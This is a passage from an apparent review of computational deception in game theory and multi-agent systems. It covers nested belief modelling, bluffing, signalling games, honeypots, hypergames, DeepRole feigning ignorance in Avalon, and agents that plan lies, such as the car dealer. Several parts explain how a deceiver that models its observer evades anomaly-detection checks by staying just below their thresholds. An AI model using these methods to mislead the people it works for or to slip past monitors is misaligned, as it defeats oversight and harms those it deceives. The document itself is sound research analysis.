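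Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce the computation needed to track what others believe. Their interactive particle filter represents a belief by a limited sample of possible interactive states. It works down through the levels of nested belief, sampling beliefs at each level and updating only those samples. The filter doesn't reduce the number of possible plans, which also grows quickly with the number of turns.

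### How much does each extra layer help?

If each extra layer of reasoning about others' beliefs multiplies the work, a deceiver needs to know how many layers are useful. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, tested this by having simulated agents that reasoned to different depths play each other at four competitive games. Three were versions of rock-paper-scissors, two of them with five actions instead of three. The fourth was Limited Bidding, in which each player has five tokens worth 1 to 5 and secretly bids one in each of five rounds. The higher token wins the round. Each token can be used only once, so bidding high early leaves a player weaker later.

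A zero-order agent in these simulations predicts its opponent's next move from the opponent's past moves alone. If the opponent has mostly played paper, the agent expects paper and plays scissors. A first-order agent puts itself in the opponent's place. If it has mostly played paper itself, it expects the opponent to play scissors, so it plays rock. A second-order agent considers that the opponent may be putting itself in the agent's place too. If the opponent has mostly played paper, the agent reasons that the opponent expects scissors and will play rock, so it plays paper.

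None of these agents knows how deeply its opponent reasons. Each keeps a prediction for every order available to it, and a confidence between 0 and 1 in each prediction that relies on theory of mind. After every round it revises the confidence with a learning speed λ:

- If the prediction was right, the new confidence is λ + (1 − λ) × the old confidence.
- If the prediction was wrong, the new confidence is (1 − λ) × the old confidence.

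With λ = 0.6, an agent's confidence of 0.9 in a given order of theory of mind rises to 0.96 after a correct prediction and falls to 0.36 after a wrong one. Its confidence in a higher order rises only if the lower orders failed to predict the same move, which makes the agent less likely to overestimate its opponent.

In all four games, first-order and second-order agents clearly beat opponents who reasoned less deeply, but third-order agents gained much less. In Limited Bidding, where de Weerd and colleagues simulated 6.5 million games for each pairing, third-order agents scored close to zero against second-order ones. Any player can guarantee an average of zero by choosing tokens at random. Fourth-order reasoning helped only in particular circumstances. The pattern also appeared in the games with five actions, so the small number of moves in ordinary rock-paper-scissors can't fully explain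 it.

The first two orders help only if the opponent has habits. In these games, depth gives no advantage over an opponent who plays randomly. The agents also assume that their opponents learn at the same speed as they do. De Weerd and colleagues point out that the beliefs an agent attributes to its opponent therefore generally differ from the opponent's actual beliefs.

Later simulations extended the finding beyond pure competition. In *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014), first-order reasoning helped trading agents make better trades, and second-order reasoning helped them further by letting them allow for competing offers. Returns again diminished above the second order. In *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017), people played a repeated negotiation game against a program without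 knowing how deeply it reasoned. They used second-order reasoning much more when the program did too. People may therefore get better at anticipating a program that relies on them to reason shallowly.

### How papers count the layers

Papers number these layers differently, so the numbers can't be compared from one paper to another. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) builds on the interactive POMDP but starts counting at −1.

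| Agent | Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi | Alon and colleagues | de Weerd and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red that always follows its fixed policy of 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | −1 | None |
| Observer who works out red's type from that policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red that gathers first to mislead that observer | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Observer who expects red to gather first | 3 | 2 | 2 |

In the last column, "red" means a habit of acting in a certain way. If the observer takes "red" to mean a goal instead, the count should go up by one, because de Weerd and colleagues define zero-order agents as unable to represent other agents' goals. *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* likewise gives "the opponent thinks that I intend to move down" as an example of second-order reasoning. So a claim that a system has second-order theory of mind means little unless we know where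 the count starts and whether it includes goals.

### Passing as a random player

Alon and colleagues use nested beliefs to study deception. They break down the long-term effect of a deceiver's action into the action's effect on the observer's belief, the belief's effect on the observer's policy, and the policy's effect on what the observer does next.

Their main test is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives 1 unit of money and offers the observer a share of it, in steps of 0.1. If the observer accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything.

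The observer assumes it faces one of three simple senders. One makes offers at random. The other two are threshold senders, which insist on keeping at least 0.1 and at least 0.5 of the money respectively. They usually open with an offer near zero and raise it if the observer refuses. The observer infers the sender's type with Bayes' rule. It refuses low offers from a threshold sender to push them up, but accepts every offer from a random sender because refusing has no effect on the next one.

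This works well against the three senders on the observer's list. The deceiver is a fourth kind, which has one of the same two thresholds but can also simulate how the observer will update its belief and then act. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would be very unlikely to make. Suppose a threshold sender opens with 0.5 once in 200 games. A random sender does so once in 11 games, because it picks from 11 possible offers. One such offer then multiplies the odds that the sender is random, rather than a threshold sender, by about 18.

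The deceiver then cuts its offers sharply, and the observer keeps accepting them. A random sender is equally likely to make any offer, so a run of low offers is as likely as any other particular sequence. Such a run would count against the random type only if another type explained it better. A threshold sender doesn't explain the run well, because it repeats an offer once the observer has accepted it, and the deceiver has just lowered an accepted offer.

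The observer's belief remains false for all 12 rounds. On average, the deceiver keeps 40% more than the observer expects if its threshold is 0.1, and 70% more if it is 0.5. These figures compare the result with the observer's mistaken expectation, not with what the deceiver would have earned by playing openly. The deceiver in the simulation also has an accurate model of how the observer reasons, including how random its choices are. A real deceiver would have to estimate this.

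### Bluffing and calling the bluff

The second test is a two-player zero-sum game. The computer picks one of two payoff tables and keeps it for 12 rounds. In each round, one player chooses a row and the other chooses a column. The number where they meet is the amount the row player wins from the column player.

| Payoff table and row | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
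| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The row player may know which table is in use, but the column player has to infer it from the row player's choices, since neither sees the payoffs until the end. A simple row player that expects the column player to choose at random picks the top row in table 1, because that row is worth 2 on average and the bottom row only 2/3. In table 2 it picks the bottom row for the same reason. A column player who knows this can quickly identify the table and choose the column where it loses nothing.

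A row player that can predict the column player's reasoning first misleads it about which table is in use. In table 1, the row player opens with the bottom row, so the column player concludes that table 2 is in use and picks the left column. That choice would lose the column player nothing in table 2 but loses it 4 points in table 1. The average gap between the two players' rewards is 7 points, close to the maximum of 8.

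A column player with one more layer expects this bluff. It infers that table 1 is in use and picks the right-hand column, which wins it 2 points whenever the row player chooses the bottom row. The row player assumes that the column player has been fooled and can explain its choices only as random error, so it keeps bluffing and losing.

### Why an observer can't model every deceiver

In each of these cases, the loser had a correct rule for updating its beliefs, but its list of possible opponents left out the real one. The running example shows why a longer list would not be enough to fix this.

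Suppose an observer has learned to expect red to gather first, every time. If it sees the agent gather, its probability of red is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 0.56. That is above one half, so it stays on guard and red ends up with nothing. But the observer also concludes that any agent that approaches must be green, because it believes red never does. A red agent that thinks one layer deeper can therefore do even better than the first deceiver did against a shallower observer. It approaches openly, collects 1 point, and then wins the other 2 because the observer is certain that it is green.

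An observer can always add another layer of modelling, but its list of possible deceivers will still leave out the agent one layer above it. To include every possible deceiver, the observer would have to model an agent that models the observer completely, including the model the observer is still building. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this self-reference to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any sufficiently rich mathematical system contains true statements that can't be proved within it, and to the halting problem, the proof that no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. They add that some results in game theory suggest agents can still play almost optimally, though they had not established whether those results apply to their framework.

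This limit concerns what an observer can guarantee against every opponent. In practice, a deeper deceiver may not exist, or may gain little. The third-order agents in the bidding game reasoned one layer deeper than their opponents and earned almost nothing extra.

### Detecting a deceiver without understanding it

An observer that can't explain an opponent's behaviour may still notice that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues add two checks to the observer's ordinary reasoning and call the result ℵ-IPOMDP (aleph-IPOMDP). The observer applies both checks to each opponent type on its list.

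The first check is whether the opponent's actions are typical of that type. If the type acts independently on each turn, the observer compares the frequency of each action with the expected frequency. If the type reacts to earlier events, the observer simulates many sequences of its actions and compresses them with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress better than random ones. If the real sequence compresses much better or much worse than the simulated ones, the observer rules out that type. Over enough turns, a compression test could also detect the strictly alternating agent, whose action frequencies match a scout's.

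The second check, which also uses simulations, compares the observer's total reward so far with the reward it would expect from that type. This makes it harder for a deceiver to profit, because even if it imitates a random sender's style perfectly, it gains only when the observer ends up with less than a random sender would have given.

The observer permanently rules out any type that fails either check. When no types remain, it concludes that none of its models fits the opponent and stops acting on its beliefs. In a game of pure conflict, it switches to minimax, the policy with the best worst-case result. In the ultimatum game, it uses a "grim trigger", refusing every further offer so that both players get nothing for the rest of the game. This is meant to deter a deceiver who can foresee the refusal.

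Alon and colleagues let the deceiver know exactly how the checks work. In the ultimatum game, it still poses as a random sender, but it has to vary its offers and give away enough money to keep the observer's total within the expected range. With one setting of the checks, the ratio of the deceiver's total reward to the observer's fell by more than 40%. The deceiver eventually repeated itself too often and set off the alarm.

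In the row-and-column game, the researchers gave the checks to the bluffing row player that had been losing to the deeper column player. The payoffs are hidden during play, so only the check on typical behaviour could help. Once the row player detected that the column player was not choosing as a fooled opponent would, it switched to minimax, which in table 1 means playing the top row. An honest row player would make the same choice. The column player's best reply was then the middle column, and both players earned zero. The row player could no longer gain by bluffing, but it stopped losing to the deeper column player.

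### What the defence costs

The observer has to decide how much deviation to tolerate, and no setting works well against every sender. Alon and colleagues tried five values for each check. Strict settings often made the observer mistake a genuinely random sender for a deceiver, refuse all further offers and lose money that an unsuspecting observer would have collected. Against the deceiver with the lower threshold, some settings reduced the observer's reward only slightly, while others reduced it by more than half. The deceiver with the higher threshold would not make the offers needed to pass the checks unless the settings were lax, because those offers were not worthwhile for it.

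The gap between the players can therefore shrink even when both are worse off. The observer's income is a better measure of protection than the ratio, and by that measure the results are mixed.

The deceiver can also use its model of the observer to predict what will set off the alarm and stay just below that point. The checks then lead it to deceive more carefully, though it gains less by doing so. Alon and colleagues cite Goodhart's law here, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control.

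False alarms can also occur because an honest opponent makes a mistake or because the observer started with the wrong idea of how ordinary opponents behave. Even unexpected generosity can trigger the checks, and permanently refusing to cooperate is a poor response to that. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a degree of confidence, so that the observer could react more mildly to weak evidence. They also suggest that a suspicious observer could reason more deeply instead of withdrawing, but this would require another layer of modelling, and its opponent could respond by adding one too.

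## Can an observer who expects deception still be deceived?

The observers in the previous section lost because their list of possible opponents left out the real one. Game theorists usually assume instead that each player knows the other's policy exactly and is unsure only of the other's type. Deception is still possible under this assumption, just as poker players who know that their opponents bluff still fold winning hands.

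The standard model is the signalling game. Chance picks the deceiver's type, and the deceiver sees it and acts. The observer sees the action but not the type, then responds. The usual solution, which Sobel (2019) adopts in *Lying and Deception in Games*, is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best reply to the other's. The observer forms its beliefs by applying Bayes' rule to the deceiver's actual policy.

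### A bluff that the other player expects

Suppose a pot holds 1 point, and a bettor is equally likely to get a strong hand, which beats the caller's, or a weak hand, which loses to it. The bettor can check, in which case the higher hand takes the pot, or bet 1 point. After a bet, the caller can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet.

In equilibrium, the bettor bets with every strong hand and half of its weak hands. Half of all deals give it a strong hand, so it bets a strong hand on half of deals and bluffs on a quarter, which makes one bet in three a bluff. A call wins 2 points against a bluff (the pot and the bet) and loses 1 otherwise, so it averages zero, the same as folding. The caller calls half of all bets. A bluff is therefore equally likely to win 1 point or lose 1 point, and it also averages zero, the same as checking a weak hand. Neither player can gain by changing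 its policy alone.

| Bettor's policy | Caller's best reply | Average from a strong hand | Average from a weak hand | Bettor's overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluff | Always fold | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bluff with half of the weak hands | Call half the time | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Bluff with every weak hand | Always call | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |

The bluffs themselves earn nothing. They pay because the caller can no longer fold to every bet, so strong hands win more.

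### In what sense is the caller deceived?

After a bet, the caller's probability that the hand is weak falls from 1/2 to 1/3. After a check, it rises to 1. The bettor bets on three-quarters of all deals, so the caller's average belief is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, which is how often the hand is weak. The caller's beliefs are therefore correct on average. But every bluff moves the caller's belief away from the truth, and the caller folds the better hand in response to half of the bluffs.

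Sobel counts this as deception. By his definition, a sender deceives if its message leaves the receiver's beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. A bettor with a weak hand could have checked, which would have revealed that the hand was weak. The economists David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel use "deception" only for actions that cause a mistaken inference. The caller makes no such mistake, because 1/3 is the right probability given what it has seen. Sobel's definition is more useful for judging the bettor's conduct in a single hand, while Ettinger and Jehiel's is more useful for asking whether the caller could have reasoned better.

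Sobel also shows that lies do no harm when the listener fully expects them. If every red agent says "I am green", every green agent says "I am red", and the listener knows this, the listener can work out each agent's true colour.

### What happens to red's disguise

In the running example, gathering wood made an agent look green because the observer assumed that red gathers only 20% of the time. Suppose red gathers 80% of the time and the observer knows it:

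P(red after "gather") = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.5

Gathering no longer lowers suspicion. Approaching no longer raises it either, since both colours now approach 20% of the time.

Red and the observer also stop outguessing each other at this point in the two-turn game, where red gets 1 point for approaching first and 2 points later if the observer leaves. If the observer expected red to gather less than 80% of the time, it would leave after seeing red gather wood, so red would do best to gather every time. If it expected red to gather more often than that, it would take an approach as a sign of green, so red would do best to approach. The two actions reveal nothing only at exactly 80%, where the observer's belief stays at 0.5 and it is indifferent between guarding and leaving. In one equilibrium, it leaves half the time after seeing red gather and never after seeing it approach,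 so red averages 1 point from either action. Red got 2 points for gathering first against the naive observer in the previous section, so an observer who expects the disguise halves red's score.

By Sobel's test, red isn't deceiving anyone in this equilibrium, because no action it could take would give the observer more information. But the observer can't tell the colours apart, even though it would soon have identified a red agent that followed its ordinary policy.

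### Honeypots that attackers know about

Attackers know that network defenders use decoys called honeypots, so a defender can't count on surprise. *A Game Theoretic Investigation of Deception in Network Security* (Carroll and Grosu, 2011) models this as a signalling game in which the defender can disguise a honeypot as a normal system or a normal system as a honeypot. Carroll and Grosu work out which of the defender's strategies can be part of a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

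A defender can also make real machines look fake, though the benefit is less obvious. Suppose a network has eight real machines and two honeypots, and an attacker gains 1 point by breaking into a real machine and loses 2 by entering a honeypot. If all ten look alike, a random attack gains 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points on average, so the attacker goes ahead. Suppose instead that the defender leaves the honeypots recognisable and makes three real machines look like them. A random attack on one of these five machines now scores 3/5 × 1 − 2/5 × 2 = −0.2 points on average. Even an attacker who knows that three of the five are real will leave them all alone, because it can't tell which three, so the disguised machines are safe.

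This works only if the defender sticks to the plan. Once attackers avoid everything that looks like a honeypot, the defender is tempted to disguise the other five real machines too. Attackers who anticipate this again expect an average gain of 0.4, so they attack. In the betting game, bluffing too often loses the bettor money, which limits bluffing. If disguising a machine carries no penalty, nothing similar limits it, so the defender needs either such a penalty or a way to commit to the plan.

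The share of honeypots also matters. With these payoffs, an attacker who can't tell the machines apart stays away once more than a third of them are honeypots. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025) finds three equilibrium regimes in its own model, depending on the initial share of honeypots, and calculates the share and signalling policy that together serve the network best. It also proves that players who learn by a form of fictitious play reach the defender's preferred equilibrium, provided the share stays close to the optimum but isn't fixed exactly there.

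In an ordinary signalling game, the observer cannot detect deception as it happens. *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security using Signaling Games* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2017) gives the observer some probability of detecting it. In the betting game, this kind of detection can make the bettor bluff more often. Suppose the caller spots one bluff in five and never mistakes a strong hand for a bluff. In the new equilibrium, the bettor bluffs with 62.5% of its weak hands instead of 50%, because the caller now trusts a bet more when it shows no sign of bluffing and calls only 37.5% of such bets. The caller still does better, averaging about 0.31 points a hand instead of 0.25, so the bluffing rate alone is a misleading measure of whether detection helps.

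### Observers who know only averages

Both the caller and the attacker know the other side's policy in every situation. *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) drops this assumption. Its observers have coarse expectations, meaning they know how each type behaves on average over a group of situations but not in each one. The averages are correct, but the observers make errors by applying them to every situation in the group.

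Suppose red cares about the observer's opinion on only one turn in ten. It gathers on those turns and approaches on all the others, while green gathers 80% of the time on every turn. The observer knows that red gathers 10% of the time overall. When it sees the agent gather on a turn that matters, it calculates the probability that the agent is red as 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 0.11. The correct probability is 1 / (1 + 0.8), or about 0.56, because red always gathers on those turns. The trick works until the turns that matter make up 80% of the total. In one of Ettinger and Jehiel's examples, which has the same structure, people who generally avoid eye contact make eye contact when they have something to gain, and their victims apply the general rule that someone who makes eye contact is honest.

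In *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, Jehiel (2026) defines the expected behaviour in a group of situations as the average of the behaviour in each one, weighted by how often that situation occurs. Common situations therefore dominate the average, and a deceiver can exploit the rare ones. He links this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what people do by who they are and to pay too little attention to their circumstances.

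*Towards a Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005), an earlier version of the theory, analyses a game that two players play twice. The column player pays the row player the amount shown.

| Row | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 5 | 3 |
| Middle | 0 | 7 |
| Bottom | 5.5 | 0 |

If both players are fully rational, they choose at random in fixed proportions, and the row player wins an average of 70/9 (about 7.8) points over the two rounds. The column player can limit its average loss to this amount whatever the row player does.

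Now suppose there are two equally likely types of row player. The simple type knows only the column player's average behaviour and picks the top row in both rounds. The deceiver fully understands the column player's policy and picks the top row first and the middle row second. The column player, who is the observer, knows that the simple type always picks the top row and that the deceiver picks it half the time, but not that the deceiver always picks the top row in round one.

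1. In round one, the observer expects the top row with probability 3/4. The left column would then cost it 3.75 points on average and the right column 4, so it picks left. The row player picks the top row and wins 5.
2. The observer updates its belief. The probability of the simple type becomes (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 2/3.
3. In round two, it therefore expects the top row with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. The right column would cost about 3.7 points and the left column about 4.2, so it picks right.
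4. The deceiver picks the middle row and wins 7.

The deceiver earns 12 points and the simple type 8, so the observer loses 10 on average, more than the 7.8 it could have guaranteed. To look like the simple type, the deceiver plays the top row in round one, which gives up half a point compared with the 5.5 it would have earned from the bottom row. A fully rational observer would know that both types open with the top row, so it would learn nothing from round one. It would pick right first and left second, and the deceiver would win only 3 points with the same moves.

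The observer would have lost less if it had ignored its beliefs and chosen at random in the equilibrium proportions. Its partial knowledge hurt it because that knowledge seemed good enough to act on. Unlike a poker bluffer, the deceiver here earns more than it could against a perfect reasoner.

The weak point of the theory is how players group situations. Jehiel acknowledges that in almost all applications so far, the modeller chooses each player's grouping. A modeller who can choose any grouping can explain a lot of behaviour after the fact. He suggests several justifications, for example that people receive only aggregate statistics about past play, or that they simplify the data to learn faster. He also describes a 2011 experiment in which people played two different games. When the feedback on their opponents' behaviour combined both games, their play broadly matched the theory. But that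 experiment had no private information and no second stage, and the deception in the two-round game depends on both.

### Players who see different games

A coarse observer at least knows the rules and the payoffs. In a hypergame, a framework that Peter Bennett introduced in the 1970s, players may disagree about who is playing, which actions exist or what the outcomes are worth. Each has its own perceived game and reasons within it. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, set out the levels as follows:

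- At level 0, everyone sees the same game.
- At level 1, players see different games and don't realise it.
- At level 2, at least one player knows that others may see a different game, and reasons about which game they see.
- At level 3, a player also reasons about which game others think their opponents see.

Trencsenyi and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to show how players can perceive the same game differently. Suppose one player doesn't know that scissors exists. In its perceived game, paper beats rock and nothing beats paper, so it plays paper. A level-2 opponent predicts this and plays scissors. Bennett called such an outcome strategic surprise. If the victim sees the move and corrects its understanding of the game, the surprise can work only once.

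A hypergame Nash equilibrium is a set of policies that is an equilibrium in every game that any player has in mind. Rock-paper-scissors has no such equilibrium if one player is unaware of scissors, because the full game's only equilibrium requires each player to use scissors a third of the time, and the unaware player's version of the game doesn't include scissors.

A false belief lasts longer when nothing during play contradicts it. Suppose red and the observer each choose a wood to harvest, and get nothing if they choose the same one. The north wood is worth 5 points and the south wood 2, but red has convinced the observer that the north wood is worth only 1. If red goes north and the observer goes south, neither would gain by switching alone, either in the true game or in the game as the observer sees it, so this is a hypergame equilibrium. The observer always gets the 2 points it expects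 and never visits the north wood, so it never discovers the error.

Russell Vane and Paul Lehner developed a different version in 2000, the hypergame normal form, for a player who is unsure how its opponent sees the game. The player lists several possible opponents, gives each a probability, and averages their policies. A companion measure, hypergame expected utility, adds a number g for the fear of being outguessed:

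value of a plan = (1 − g) × (average result against the expected opponent) + g × (worst result)

In the review's rock-paper-scissors example, the player assigns a probability of 0.5 to an opponent who chooses only between rock and paper, 0.25 to one who plays as people do online, and 0.25 to one who chooses evenly among all three moves. On average, this opponent plays rock about 41% of the time, paper 42% and scissors 17%. Against that mix, paper has an expected payoff of about 0.25, while the equilibrium policy has an expected payoff of 0. The worst result for paper is −1, so paper is the better choice only if g, the weight the player gives to that result, is below about 0.2. This weight matters because an opponent could pretend not to know about scissors to get the player to choose paper.

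Trencsenyi and colleagues reviewed work on hypergame theory and found 49 studies in which hypergames support an agent's own decisions. Nearly half are theoretical, with no running system. Of the 15 they class as practical, 9 use simplified versions, for example by keeping the players' subjective games but dropping the hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs, or by using only the expected-utility formula. The reviewers count Aitchison and colleagues' work on Rescue the General as practical, but say it draws on hypergames only as a concept. All 11 studies that rely on Vane and Lehner's normal form alone are about computer security, and the reviewers suspect that the form's fixed table is too rigid for most agents. They also found no general-purpose language that would let an agent represent and reason about a hypergame. Hypergames can describe almost any misunderstanding, but a programmer still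 has to write down the ones an agent should consider.

### DeepRole: bluffing in a game of hidden teams

The games discussed so far are small enough to solve by hand. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepRole, which looks for strong policies in a much larger game, the five-player version of the board game Avalon.

Three of the players belong to the Resistance and two are Spies. The Spies and one member of the Resistance, Merlin, know which side everyone is on. In each round, players take turns to propose a team of two or three for a mission, and everyone votes openly on the proposal. Once a majority approves a team, each of its members secretly chooses success or failure. Resistance players must choose success, and a single Spy can make the mission fail. Everyone then learns how many players chose failure, but not who. The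 Spies win after three failed missions, or if players vote down five proposals in a row. After three successful missions, one of the Spies, the Assassin, guesses who Merlin is. The Spies win if the guess is correct, and otherwise the Resistance wins. Merlin therefore has to use its knowledge without revealing that it has any.

DeepRole's main tool is counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm that had already produced strong poker programs. The algorithm simulates the game many times. At each decision point, it records each action's regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the current policy. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive total regrets. If betting has a total of 3 and checking a total of 1, it will bet three times in four. "Counterfactual" means that the algorithm weights each result by the probability that chance and the other players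 would lead to that decision point, assuming the player's own actions always led there.

In the betting game, this leads to bluffing. If the caller folds to every bet, a bettor with a weak hand accumulates regret for not betting, so it starts to bluff. The caller then accumulates regret for folding and starts to call. In two-player games with directly opposed interests, the average of the policies converges to an equilibrium, which in this game has the bettor bluffing on half of its weak hands. Serrino and colleagues point out that convergence is not guaranteed with more than two players, so DeepRole's policy in Avalon may not be an equilibrium.

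Avalon also required a new way of tracking beliefs, because players act in secret during missions. There are 60 ways to assign the roles, and DeepRole keeps a probability for each:

P(assignment after the events) ∝ P(assignment before) × (0 if the events rule it out, otherwise 1) × P(each player's actions | assignment)

The middle term is the deductive step. If a two-player mission fails, at least one of the two must be a Spy, which rules out 18 of the 60 assignments. Without this step, the algorithm would still give those assignments some probability, because it calculates each player's likely actions separately and doesn't account for the fact that two loyal players can't produce a failure together.

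The full game has at least 10⁵⁶ distinct situations from the players' points of view, far too many to search. DeepRole therefore searches only part of the way ahead and uses neural networks to estimate the Resistance's chance of winning from there under each role assignment. It has 45 networks, one for each combination of past successes, past failures and proposals in the current round. Serrino and colleagues trained them without data from human play, working backwards from the end of the game so that each network could learn from those for later stages.

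DeepRole then played on a website for Avalon enthusiasts. The human players knew which players were programs. They could use the chat, but DeepRole neither read nor wrote messages.

| Fifth player and role | Win rate with four DeepRole agents | Win rate with four humans |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRole, all roles | 46.9% | 60.0% |
| Human, all roles | 38.8% | 48.1% |
| DeepRole as Resistance | 34.4% | 51.4% |
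| Human as Resistance | 25.6% | 40.3% |
| DeepRole as Spy | 65.6% | 67.4% |
| Human as Spy | 57.8% | 59.7% |

In games among five DeepRole agents, the Spies won about two-thirds of the time, even though they had more to hide and every agent reasoned as though the others might be hiding something. The comparison among DeepRole agents is reliable because it rests on thousands of games. DeepRole played only 80 games as the single program among four humans, so its overall advantage there is about twice the standard error, and its advantages in each role are too uncertain to rely on individually.

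Serrino and colleagues cite a human player's online commentary on a game in which DeepRole played Merlin. The human, an ordinary member of the Resistance, had worked out who the Spies were and grew exasperated when a teammate kept rejecting missions that contained no Spies. The teammate was Merlin, and the Resistance eventually won. Serrino and colleagues say Merlin was rejecting good missions to seem not to know who the Spies were. In another game, a human Merlin repeatedly proposed teams with no Spies, and DeepRole's Assassin identified him.

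Nobody had programmed DeepRole to feign ignorance or rewarded it for doing so. Its calculations count only wins and losses, but these can depend on the Assassin's guess, which in turn depends on how Merlin has voted. If Merlin approved every team without Spies, and the two other members of the Resistance had each rejected at least one, the Assassin would know who Merlin was. If Merlin rejects such teams as often as the others do, the Assassin has only a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. Regret for the lost games therefore pushes Merlin's policy towards some votes against teams without Spies, just as regret for checking pushes a bettor towards bluffing. This explains why such behaviour should appear, although commentary on two games doesn't show how common it is.

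DeepRole could also be fooled. When it played for the Resistance with four humans, the probability it assigned to the true pair of Spies rose quickly in games where three missions succeeded. In games where three missions failed, it often had not identified the Spies. DeepRole calculates its beliefs from the policies it has computed for each role, so it expects only the kind of deception it would use itself, and human Spies may play differently.

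## How can a program be given an intention to deceive?

When DeepRole played Merlin, it hid its information only because doing so won games. A programmer can instead make misleading another agent an explicit goal, by giving an agent a desire about what the other will believe and a way to reason about how to bring that belief about. Anyone who reads the program can then see why the agent misled the other.

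### Lying about a goal

In early work on negotiation, agents could lie but had no model of anyone's mind. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1991), in *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, dropped the common assumption that negotiating programs know each other's goals or declare them truthfully. They showed that agents that rearrange blocks can benefit from lying in some scenarios. *The case of the lying postman* studies the same problem for agents that deliver letters, where the arithmetic is easier to follow.

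Suppose two postmen, A and B, work on a circular road eight miles long that starts and ends at the post office. A has a letter for a house one mile away and another for a house three miles away in the other direction. B has a letter for a house four miles away by either route. Alone, each would walk eight miles. Before leaving, they declare their letters and may redistribute them, but neither accepts a longer walk than he would have had alone.

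If both are honest, they toss a coin. The loser carries all three letters round the circle and the winner stays behind, so each expects to walk four miles. Now suppose A hides the letter for the nearest house. A appears to need only six miles, so B can't expect it to walk all eight. The only division that saves any walking is for B to take both declared letters, and B then walks the same eight miles as before. A secretly delivers the hidden letter, walking two miles instead of the expected four.

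### When the lie stops paying

A gains only if it knows B's round or guesses it correctly. If B's only letter were also for the nearest house, an honest A would toss a coin with B over who goes there and expect to walk seven miles. If A hid its own letter for that house, the two would have no delivery to share, and A would walk all eight miles.

The negotiators can also change the kind of deal they make. Suppose they agree that A will deliver everything with probability p, and choose p to maximise the product of their expected savings. With one letter hidden, A appears to save 6 − 8p miles and B saves 8p, so they settle on p = 3/8. But A still has to deliver the hidden letter whether or not it wins the toss:

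A's expected walk = 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25 miles

A would have travelled 4 miles if it had told the truth, so it no longer gains by lying. Inventing a letter backfires under the same rule. In one example, a postman that pretends to have an extra letter for a distant house raises its own chance of having to deliver everything from 1/2 to 3/4.

This remedy works because nobody else will deliver a hidden letter. In a world of blocks, the other agent may achieve a hidden goal by accident. Suppose two agents would each need eight moves to build what they want alone, but together can build both arrangements in eight moves, four each. If one agent claims to want something simpler that it could build alone in two moves, it has to make only two of the eight. The liar then saves six moves instead of four, provided that the only arrangement satisfying both declared goals also satisfies its real one.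 Making the deal probabilistic doesn't remove this gain.

A does not need to consider whether B will believe a declaration, because the rules make both sides bargain as though every declaration were true. Sakama, Son and Pontelli (2011), in *A Logical Formulation for Negotiation among Dishonest Agents*, went further by encoding deliberately false or inaccurate information in the agents' own knowledge bases, for use when it would bring about a desired outcome. They used abductive logic programming, in which a program reasons backwards from a conclusion to assumptions that would support it. Outside a fixed protocol, a deceiver also needs to know which conclusions the observer will draw and whether the observer trusts the deceiver.

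### A dealer with beliefs and desires

A belief-desire-intention agent stores what it takes to be true separately from what it wants, and commits to actions that should bring about what it wants. Fiorella de Rosis, Cristiano Castelfranchi and colleagues published a simulation of deliberate deception in 2003 and applied it to Turing's imitation game, in which a player tries to make an interrogator misidentify it. Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) built a deceiver as a belief-desire-intention agent in *Modelling Deception using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* and implemented it in Jason, a programming language for agents.

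In their example, a dealer wants to sell an unsafe car. The dealer believes the car is unsafe and not worth buying, but wants the buyer to conclude that it should buy. It also has a model of the buyer, who doesn't know whether the car is safe and would buy a car it believed to be safe. The dealer assumes by default that the buyer believes what it hears.

1. The buyer asks whether the car is safe.
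2. The dealer simulates answering "no". The buyer would believe that the car is unsafe and would have no reason to buy it, so this answer doesn't satisfy the dealer's desire.
3. The dealer simulates answering "yes". The buyer would believe that the car is safe, apply its rule about safe cars and conclude that it should buy.
4. The dealer estimates its chance of success by multiplying the buyer's trust in it, its own skill at reading that trust, and its confidence in its model of the buyer.
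5. The dealer compares the estimate with a threshold, which is 0.25 for a "reckless" dealer and 0.75 for a "cautious" one. If the estimate is high enough, it says "yes". Otherwise it tells the truth.
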